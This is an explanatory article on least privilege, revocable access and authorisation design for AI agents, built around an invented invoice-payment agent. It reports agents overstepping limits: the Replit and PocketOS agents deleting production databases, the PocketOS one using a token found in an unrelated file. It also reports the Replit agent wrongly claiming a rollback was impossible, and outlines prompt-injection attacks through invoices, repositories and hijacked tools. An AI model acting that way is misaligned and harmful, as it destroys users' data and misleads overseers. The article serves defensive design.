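# Least Privilege, Revocable Access and Kill Switches for AI Agents

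## How AI agents obtain access, and what least privilege means

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, without a person approving each step. Agents write code, answer customers and pay bills. To do these tasks, an agent needs access to other systems, and the people who run those systems have to decide how much access to give it, how long that access should last and how to cut the agent off if something goes wrong.

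Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, covers the first two decisions: a user or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Revocation and kill switches are for cutting an agent off. Revocation withdraws access before it would have expired. A kill switch is a prepared control outside the agent's reach that stops the agent or removes its ability to act. All of these limit what an agent can do, but an agent with exactly the right permissions can still make a wrong choice, such as paying the wrong bill.

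The example from here on is an invented company whose finance department uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent pays one invoice a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. The average invoice is €2,000, so it pays out about €120,000 an hour and €960,000 a day.

### The parts of an agent

A language model only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or move money directly. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does that work. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a model calling tools in a loop.

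A tool is often a thin layer over an existing interface, with a description added so that a model can find the tool and fill in its inputs, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software and data. MCP's initial design had no authentication, but its developers added it later.

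Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes and past results that lasts from one session to the next. Memory is useful, but Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that an agent can bring up sensitive data from an earlier session in a later, unrelated one.

Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity or permission. A model that can read a password can repeat it, for instance in an email, so designers try to keep credentials out of the text the model reads. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock has the harness hold a secret key, and a stolen token is useless without that key. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives callers only a reference to them.

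### One payment, from instruction to bank

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, gives an example of an invoice agent much like the invented one. The account below follows the guide's design and adds the bank.

A clerk in accounts payable logs in and tells the agent to pay the invoices due today. The login proves who the clerk is. The company's identity service then issues the agent a token that names both the clerk and the agent and allows a few operations, such as viewing invoices and proposing payments for certain cost centres.

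The agent fetches an invoice from the document store. It proves its own identity with a short-lived credential, and the store checks that the credential covers reading invoices. The model picks out the supplier, the amount and the due date. The agent then retrieves the original order from the purchasing system, where it has read-only access, and the model compares the invoice with the order. The agent has not yet changed anything outside itself.

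The model's output contains a request to pay a supplier €1,850. The harness sends it to a tool gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that checks and logs each call and can refuse it. The payment system behind the gateway separately checks whether the agent has the right role, whether the amount is under the limit, whether the supplier is on the approved list and whether a person has to sign off. If everything passes, the payment order goes to the bank, where the action takes effect.

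In the invented company, all the checks on the agent happen before an order reaches the bank. The bank receives the order from the company's payment system, under the company's own credential, and cannot tell whether a clerk or a model chose the supplier. The hand-over from a tool to the system behind it is generally a weak spot. South notes that MCP does not yet fully standardise how a tool server authenticates to that system on the agent's behalf, and that developers often build their own solutions.

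### What the systems check

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that user or program may perform a particular operation on a particular resource. In that story, the clerk's login is authentication, and the payment system's check of the amount and supplier is authorisation.

The Coalition for Secure AI's sample authorisation rule lets its invoice agent submit a payment if the agent holds the invoice-agent role, the person it acts for is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list and a risk score is below 70. If the limit is in euros, the average €2,000 invoice falls within it and a €7,000 invoice exceeds it. South recommends separating the component that intercepts the request from the one that applies the rule, so that a security team can manage the rules centrally while application developers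 get on with their own work.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), treats each boundary between systems as needing its own permission decision. For example, an agent with access to a document does not necessarily have the right to send it to anyone. The survey also separates the tools an agent can call from the actions it has permission to take. A payment tool on the model's list shows that the agent can technically make payments, but does not give it permission to make them.

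An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that contains or points to its holder's permissions. Its scope is the set of operations and resources it covers, which can be broad ("payments") or narrow. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a narrow example, Google's protocol for payments by agents, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. A mandate to pay one supplier €1,850 cannot be used to pay another.

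Delegation means that a person or agent passes some of their own access to another agent, as the clerk does here. Deciding how long tokens should last and making revocation reach every system that accepts them are separate engineering problems.

### Borrowed access or an identity of its own

The quickest way to set up the invoice agent would be to let it use the clerk's login. It could then do everything the clerk can do, including work unrelated to invoices, and the log would show 480 payments a day by the clerk. South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, so an investigator can't tell which of them took an action. Sharing the login also makes the agent awkward to stop, because blocking the login blocks the clerk too.

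Companies have also long used service accounts, which are logins that belong to a piece of software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sharply criticizes them as a model for agents, because developers create them with long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews. Agents add to the difficulty because they choose their actions while running, from inputs their developers never saw, and can delegate to other agents.

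Most recent proposals instead give the agent its own identity and have the user delegate authority to it. *AI Identity* describes the usual mechanism. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token with the user in one field and the agent in another. The system that receives this token can then check both. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires every action to pass two checks, one on the agent's own identity and one on the authority delegated to it.

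The lower of the two limits therefore applies. Suppose the invoice agent may pay up to €5,000 and the clerk up to €10,000. The agent can then pay up to €5,000 when working for the clerk, but only up to €1,000 when working for a trainee whose limit is €1,000.

This does not cover every case. If the agent runs at night on a schedule, no clerk has logged in, so it must rely on its own rights or on a delegation that someone set up earlier. It is also unclear whose limits apply when the agent works for a whole department, such as finance. According to South, no popular protocol supports an agent shared by several people with different permissions.

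### Least privilege and its companions

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They were writing about computers that many people used at once. In one of their examples, an airline's reservation clerks can book and cancel seats but cannot print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list has to go to a manager.

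Their main reason was to limit the harm a program can do through an accident or an error. Another was that when someone misuses a privilege, fewer programs need auditing if few hold it. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and purchase orders and to submit payments up to a limit, but it doesn't need to edit supplier records. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how an attacker's planted text can lead an invoice agent with broad write access to alter those records and start fraudulent payments.

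Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles in all, and three of the others matter a good deal for agents.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that access is denied unless someone has granted it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the company keeps a list of approved suppliers and forgets one, that supplier will call to say it hasn't been paid. If the company instead keeps a list of blocked suppliers and forgets a fraudster, the fraudster gets paid and nobody reports the mistake.

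*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Suppose the payment system checked the invoice agent's permission at 9:00 and relied on the result until 10:00. If a manager withdrew the permission at 9:01, the agent could still make about 59 payments, worth some €118,000.

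*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception is enough to compromise the system. In the invoice example, the agent might pay suppliers but be unable to add new ones, which an employee would have to approve.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard security practice, but complete mediation had not been widely adopted. This is a little worrying because designs for agents rely heavily on complete mediation. The Coalition for Secure AI, for example, requires a check at every step of a chain and again at the final tool or database. Many companies probably don't have such checks in their existing software. Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings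 rather than absolute rules, and a violation as a reason to look at the design again.

### Why agents are harder to fit than ordinary programs

With an ordinary program, someone can work out the minimum privileges in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a phone app, which does a fixed set of things. Its developer chooses permissions to match, and a reviewer can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent instead gets its task in everyday language, so there is no such code to read. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and the agent needs to open one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and nobody could have listed either set before hearing the request.

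The same problem arises in accounts payable when an invoice arrives without an order number. The agent could search the purchasing system, look through the buyer's email or write to the supplier, and each route needs different access. A grant that covers all three is wider than most payments require, but a narrower one would leave the agent unable to process some invoices. The US standards institute NIST has no settled answer either. In its draft for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable when it is deployed.

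Zhou and Zhang point out that information can legitimately influence an agent's decision without carrying any authority. An invoice should determine how much the agent pays, but not which bank accounts are approved. Yet the model receives both the invoice and its instructions as text. Silverlock therefore insists that an instruction to the model, such as telling it to stay out of a certain system, is not an access boundary, and that the harness and the network should enforce access limits.

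The other difficulty is that the person who sets the task may not know how to express its limits as permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability warns that people who have to translate their protection needs into a very different language will make errors. The clerk who types "pay what's due today" probably knows nothing about token scopes. South adds that a button click clearly records what a user wanted, whereas an agent given a forwarded email or a scanned invoice with a spoken comment has to infer how much authority came with it. Asking the clerk to confirm each step would mean at least 480 confirmations a day, and South expects people who face large numbers of such requests to approve them by reflex.

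So somebody or something else has to write the policy. Zhang and colleagues think that fixed, hand-written policies soon become inadequate for agents, and they propose software that uses task outcomes to learn how much data to release. In their own tests, the agent stayed useful and privacy risks fell substantially. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if any safeguard built on a language model refuses correctly 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Zhang and colleagues partly address this risk by keeping a fixed, rule-based filter behind the learned part.

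In Silverlock, someone who knows the task writes a template for it once. Every run starts from that template, and the agent cannot widen the access it grants. This suits the invoice agent because one template covers all 480 payments, and unusual invoices can go to a person. It is much less useful for a general office assistant that gets a different request every few minutes.

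## Why permission to act does not show that the act is safe

Suppose the finance department has written a good template for its invoice agent, with the €5,000 limit and the list of approved suppliers. A supplier mistakenly sends the same €1,850 bill a second time under a new invoice number, and the agent pays it. The agent's identity is genuine, the amount is under the limit and the supplier is on the list, so every check correctly passes, but the duplicate payment still costs the company €1,850.

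Someone writes an access rule before the action takes place, allowing a particular agent to take a class of actions, such as making payments of up to €5,000 to listed suppliers. Even if the payment system checks each payment against the rule, the rule covers only facts that its author thought of and that the system can look up. Whether a payment does harm depends on facts about that payment, such as whether the goods arrived, whether the company has already paid, and whether the bank account still belongs to the supplier. Unless the rule tests all of those facts, a payment can satisfy it and still do harm.

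An action can also be safe without being permitted. The agent isn't allowed to pay a genuine invoice for €5,200, although paying it would hurt nobody. The €5,000 limit is still useful because it caps the cost of a single wrong payment, but it doesn't make a wrong payment less likely.

### Harmful actions inside the permitted class

The duplicate invoice is a mild case of a permission that covers harmful actions along with useful ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand describe a more serious hypothetical case in their joint guidance on agents. An organisation uses an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch to every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent carries out the whole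 request because its permissions allow it.

Firewall logs record network traffic, so an investigator would want them. But permission to change files covers both installing a patch and deleting a log. The insider in the scenario doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, so a check on the requester's own rights might have stopped the deletion. The same check would have allowed it if an authorised administrator had carelessly made the request.

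Steps that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. For example, a €7,000 invoice might be over an agent's payment limit and need to go to a person. An agent told to clear the day's queue might instead pay it in two parts of €3,500, each within the limit. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem on Android phones, where an app that can read a user's email credentials and another that has internet access can leak the credentials together, though neither could alone.

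A daily spending limit would not necessarily catch the split payment. The invoice agent pays out about €960,000 on a normal day, so a limit of €1 million leaves room for another €7,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in the field. The other is enforcing rules while the agent is running.

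### The confused deputy

Sometimes an agent uses its own permissions to do what somebody else wants. In the classic account, *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to send its debugging output there. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

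The compiler had the right to write to that file, but the customer did not. The compiler had no way to specify the customer's authority for the debugging output and its own only for the statistics. Hardy rejected the obvious fix, checking file names, because customers sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. Tymshare then let programs choose which of their two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

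Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

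An AI agent is probably a more easily confused deputy than the compiler was. The compiler could at least tell a file name from an instruction. A language model receives both its instructions and the invoice as text, so it may follow an instruction that someone has written into the invoice. Planting instructions in material that an agent processes is called prompt injection. The agent then spends the company's money at the supplier's request, using a valid credential.

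Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation. In their scheme, a system would still check what authority the agent has and who delegated it. It would also check where the content behind the proposed action came from and whether that source is allowed to cause the action.

The check on content is hard to build. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as those in a tool's documentation. They compare this with web pages, which also load code from elsewhere, but a browser usually has a record of which address a script came from, and an agent has no comparably reliable record for its instructions. Capabilities would help a bit, because if the invoice agent held one for each approved supplier, planted text could not make it pay anyone else. The text might still make it pay the wrong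 supplier or pay too early.

A confused deputy is also hard to spot afterwards. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent using permissions it really has.

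### Changed circumstances and mistaken judgement

Hardy insisted that the compiler's code was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong later, when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. To notice this, somebody would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

The same thing can happen to the invoice agent even if its software and permissions don't change. The company approves a supplier in January. In May the supplier delivers faulty parts, and the company's lawyers want to withhold payment. Nobody tells the team that maintains the supplier list, so the agent pays the next invoice within a minute of receiving it. Rechecking the list before every payment wouldn't prevent this, because the list is out of date.

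The agent can also misjudge its task, even with no attacker and no stale record. A credit note, which tells the company that a supplier owes it money, looks much like an invoice. If the model misreads a €900 credit note as a bill, the agent sends €900 to a supplier that already owed the company that amount. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates to avoid reboots because its job is to maximise a system's uptime. An access rule might well allow that, because a maintenance agent plausibly needs control over updates.

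### What no algorithm can certify

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can, in general, inspect a company's permissions and determine whether they are safe, even when "safe" has a much narrower meaning than the everyday one.

Their model is a table of rights called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects can also appear as columns, because one program can have rights over another. For the invented company, a small part of the matrix might look like this:

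| | Payment system | Supplier list |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | own | own, edit |
| Clerk | pay | read |
| Invoice agent | pay | read |

Commands change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of basic operations. These operations can add or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, a command might enter "edit" in the clerk's cell for the supplier list if the manager owns that list.

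A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Harrison and colleagues stressed that leaks are often legitimate, since sharing means giving people rights. They suggested removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. The company would remove the manager, who can grant "edit", and check whether anyone else could leak it.

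The proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each position on the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the positions in order. Other rights record the symbol at each position, the machine's current state and where it is reading. The commands carry out the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether this will happen. So no algorithm can decide, for every table and set of commands, whether a right will leak.

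An algorithm can still decide whether a system is safe if nobody can create new subjects or objects, though it probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer-security textbook, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system for which the time grows only in proportion to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues said their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, but that they have to work on restricted or individual cases. A company can do the same with its own rules, and will probably find this easier if its agents cannot create further agents and pass access on to them.

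In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's paper, neither of which overturns its main theorem. They also questioned the paper's definition of safety, under which a right leaks even if a subject had it at the start, lost it and then regained it. They showed that the safety problem remains undecidable under definitions they considered more natural.

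These definitions concern only who can obtain a right, not what the holder does with it. Even if the company proved that nobody else could ever gain the right to pay, the agent already has that right and could keep paying duplicate invoices.

### Three incidents in which the credentials allowed the damage

In 2025 and 2026, three agents did damage using access that the systems around them accepted as valid. By contrast, OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 went beyond the access they had been granted.

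In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies from a live database. Lemkin had a "code and action freeze" in place, but it evidently did not remove the agent's access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this should never be possible.

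The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database with a rollback. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", and The Stack quoted a description of the feature that explicitly covered database changes. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and Masad promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

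Nobody seriously disputes the deletion, although most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts. The agent's statement that it had panicked is less reliable, because a model asked to explain its actions will generally produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Much more is disputed about the December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers reportedly let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was reportedly down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China.

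An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer involved was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this a problem of user access control, not AI autonomy. Employees said in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* that Amazon's AI tools get the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that they would normally need.

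Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Its statement doesn't describe the repair, but says the company received no customer inquiries about the interruption and now requires peer review for production access. The Decoder, citing the original *Financial Times* report, quotes a senior employee who described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

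The cause is disputed, but even if Amazon is right, its own systems authorised the deletion because someone had set up a role badly, so the authorisation was no evidence that the deletion was a good idea. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same thing, though it is hard to know whether they would have. Its retail business has since had similar worries. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) described an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of outages.

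PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential problem during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

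Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He says nobody at PocketOS knew that it also allowed everything else the company could do through the interface of Railway, its hosting provider. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups, in nine seconds. Crane never meant the agent to have the token, but Railway's systems accepted the request because the token authorized it.

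PocketOS restored its newest remaining backup, which was three months old. On the Saturday morning, its customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. After he published his account, Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway also changed its interface so that every deletion can be reversed for 48 hours.

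Crane and Railway disagree about who is to blame. Crane faults Cursor for guardrails that did not work, and Railway for tokens that customers could not restrict to one purpose. Abdelwahab replies that the interface did what it had always done for automated scripts, and that the agent had bypassed protections Railway had already built elsewhere. Tom's Hardware read his post as an admission of some fault.

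These incidents are good evidence that an accepted credential is little indication that an action is wise. They are much weaker evidence that harm would continue under well-designed permissions, because in each case the agent could do more than its task required or more than somebody expected. Separate databases, a narrower role and a token limited to domains would probably have prevented all three incidents.

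### Would fine enough permissions solve the problem?

One objection is that if permissions are too broad, an organisation could keep narrowing them until they allow only safe actions.

Ji and colleagues make this idea precise by defining privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set needed to fulfil the user's request, even if the agent's credentials allow it. They also built SEAGENT, a system that labels agents and tools, tracks how information flows between them and blocks forbidden paths. In their own tests, it stopped every attack in the benchmarks they used, while the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection.

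Many finance departments already pay an invoice only if it matches both an order and a delivery record. If the payment system enforced that match and allowed only one payment per order, it would refuse the duplicate €1,850 invoice and quite possibly the split €7,000 one. Rules can therefore cover much of what a careful clerk would check, which is a strong reason to use the tools for narrowing permissions.

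But Ji and colleagues define the minimal set using an "oracle", an imaginary source that always knows the answer, and they acknowledge that the set is often not known in advance. They also assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, but nobody attacked PocketOS. An agent that does exactly what the user wants can still do harm if the user is mistaken, for instance about whether a bill is genuine.

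Narrower rules also cause problems. At Tymshare, each new clause that let programs open more files made previously secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. Hardy's last list of conditions for opening a file had 14 "ands" and "ors". For agents that work through a screen, Christodorescu and colleagues note that rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, because the same click can mean quite different things on different pages.

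The narrowest permissions cover a single payment, as Google's signed mandates do. This works well if whoever approved the payment was right. To do the same for all 480 payments a day, someone would have to decide beforehand which invoices are correct, which is most of the agent's job.

### Would a well-tested model solve it?

The opposite approach is to worry less about permissions and more about the model. Companies give clerks broad access after seeing them do good work. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than a clerk, it seems odd to give it less access.

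Suppose the company tests its agent on 3,000 past invoices and finds no mistakes. If those invoices are a fair sample of future ones, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. But at 480 payments a day, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about one wrong payment every two days.

The cost of those errors depends on the agent's access. Under the €5,000 limit, each costs at most €5,000. An agent with the same test result that can also edit supplier records might enter one wrong account number and misdirect every later payment to that supplier, so a single error could cost more than €5,000.

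Future invoices may also differ from the test set, and a fraudster will design some to differ. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the context. The Five Eyes agencies add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. If so, even a large and realistic test could make an agent look safer than it is.

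Crane also points out that in the PocketOS incident, he was paying for what he considered the best model on the market and had given it explicit safety rules, but it still deleted the database. The incident shows that a strong model with written rules can still take a drastic step that nobody asked for. One incident doesn't establish an error rate, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

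Testing is still useful. An agent that has handled 3,000 invoices without a mistake is a better candidate for a higher payment limit than an untested one. The Five Eyes agencies are more cautious, advising organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying out €960,000 a day would probably not qualify as such a task, whatever the agent's error rate.

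### Two decisions with two owners

An organisation therefore has to decide what the agent may do, and separately whether it is safe to let the agent do it unsupervised. In the invented company, the two decisions might look like this:

| | The grant | The safety judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What may the agent read, and whom may it pay, up to what amount? | How often will it pay wrongly, what could that cost, and which payments need a person? |
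| Owner | The manager responsible for the payment system | The head of accounts payable |
| Evidence | The operations that the task needs, and a log of those the agent uses | Tests on past invoices, including duplicates and planted instructions, and an estimate of the loss before anyone would notice |
| Expires | After 90 days, or when the task changes | After 90 days, or when the model, its instructions, its tools or the mix of suppliers changes |

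The head of accounts payable cannot judge 480 payments a day individually, so they have to decide which kinds of payment can go ahead without review and which should wait for a person. Software then has to apply that decision to each payment, as complete mediation requires.

Permission to act and the judgment that the act is safe need separate expiry dates because they go out of date for different reasons. Suppose the model's developer replaces it with a new version overnight. The agent's credentials are still valid the next morning, but the company has tested only the old version. Until the new version passes the same tests, the agent can prepare payments and a clerk can approve them. That could mean 480 approvals a day, so the company should have the tests ready to run.

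## Deciding what an agent may reach

The manager responsible for the payment system has to turn "pay supplier invoices" into a list of permissions. Many agents start with far too many permissions because whoever sets them up uses an existing credential. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in stores called repositories. If the user connects it with an older, broad type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

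The extra permissions are dangerous. The same paper cites a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read that public repository would have prevented this, much as a token limited to web domains would have saved PocketOS's database. But the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which it can't do with a token that doesn't allow code changes, so people keep the broad one.

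### From a task to a list of permissions

A company starts by listing its agents and naming an owner for each. In its security advice on agents, Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity and a written statement of what it may do and why. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from Five Eyes countries recommend a trusted registry. Systems refuse any agent or key not in the registry, and someone regularly compares it with the agents actually running, which should reveal any that a team set up for a trial and forgot.

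The owner then writes down the task in enough detail to work out what access the agent needs. "Help with accounts payable" is too vague for this. If the task is instead "Pay invoices of up to €5,000 that match an open purchase order and a delivery record, to approved suppliers", the agent needs to read invoices, purchase orders, delivery records and the supplier list. The only change it needs to make is to submit payments.

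An agent should not keep permissions its task doesn't require. If it takes over a clerk's task that doesn't involve payroll, for example, it should not get the clerk's payroll access. Microsoft advises building roles around small units of work instead of teams. A month of logs shows which permissions the agent never used, although some of those may be needed only at year-end. Agents also tend to regain excess access over time. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, grants broader access than intended and doesn't revisit the decision.

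Next, the owner separates reading from writing. The Five Eyes agencies suggest distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", the part that acts. The invoice agent reads documents that outsiders wrote, sees confidential records and sends money out of the company. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's proposal would forbid any single session from combining all three. The company could instead have one agent read the invoice and fill in a form with a supplier number, an order number and an amount. A separate program without a language model would check the form and submit the payment. Text planted in an invoice could still corrupt the form, but it could no longer make the agent call the payment tool.

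The owner also requires approval from a person or a second party for actions that the company cannot easily undo, such as sending money, deleting records and changing a supplier's bank details. The Five Eyes agencies propose that several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and they want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it. Two agents built on the same model may misread the same credit note in the same way, so agreement between agents is probably a weaker check than it sounds.

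Network destinations come next. The invoice agent needs to reach the document store, the purchasing system, the tool gateway and the model. If the network blocks everything else, an agent tricked into leaking supplier data has few places to send it, though it could still hide a little in a payment reference. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that work at this level. ceLLMate intercepts web requests from an agent's browser, and AgentBound confines the programs that serve tools over MCP. Both can cover routes that a check on tool calls would miss.

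Software outside the model has to enforce all of this at every call. Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the natural point to decide, because the agent's identity, the user's delegation and the exact action are all available then. In a scenario from the Five Eyes agencies, a company checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old approvals to reach account-management functions. The agencies recommend that a central service check each request, that the agent prove its identity again before every privileged call, and that it receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges.

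Finally, the owner sets a review date. Microsoft also recommends a new approval whenever the workflow changes materially, and a joint review of all the agent's permissions, because roles that are reasonable individually can together grant too much access. Microsoft sells identity products and gives no test results for its advice, though the Five Eyes agencies recommend much the same.

### Five places to narrow access

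Permission to use the purchasing system is still broad. The company can narrow it by limiting which tools are shown to the model, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, and restricting the inputs each tool accepts, the amount of data it returns and the permissions any sub-agent inherits.

Hiding a tool is the bluntest control. The harness leaves it off the list it gives the model, and blocks the call if the model tries to use it anyway. This matters more as the number of tools grows. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Bad choices are also more likely with a long list. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they want plain descriptions in a standard format.

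An agent may not need all of a task's tools at every step. For example, it has no use for the payment tool while it is reading an invoice, which is when planted text is most likely to reach the model. The harness can withhold that tool until the purchasing system has confirmed a match.

Limits on the payment tool's inputs provide most of the protection for payments. If the tool takes a supplier number and looks up the bank account itself, the agent cannot pay an account number that it found on an invoice. The approved list offers no protection if the tool accepts any account number.

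People often overlook how much data a system returns to an agent. For example, an agent might ask about one order and an old purchasing system might return the buyer's whole history. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. Sometimes the agent doesn't need the order data, and the purchasing system could return only "matches" or "does not match".

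Sub-agents need their own limits. If the invoice agent asks a translation agent to translate a Polish invoice, it should pass on the text but none of its own access. Zhou and Zhang describe credentials that a holder can narrow before passing on but cannot widen. The Five Eyes agencies would allow unapproved delegation only if it has an expiry time and a recorded chain of who granted what to whom.

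### A policy for the invoice agent

A policy for the invented company's agent might look like this:

| | The agent may pay alone if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier is on the approved list, and the money goes to the account stored there | The payment system refuses |
| Bank details | Nobody has changed the supplier's account number in the past 30 days | A clerk phones the supplier first |
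| Amount | The payment is at most €5,000 | A clerk approves it |
| Order | All payments against the order total no more than its value, and no more than €5,000 | A clerk approves it |
| Supplier's daily total | It stays within €10,000 | A clerk approves it |
| Hourly total | It stays within €150,000 | The payment waits for the next hour |
| Daily total | It stays within €1 million | The finance manager decides |

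The agent has no tool for editing suppliers, deleting records or starting other agents. The rule on orders catches two earlier problems, because a second payment of the €1,850 bill would exceed the value of its order, and the two halves of a €7,000 invoice would together exceed €5,000.

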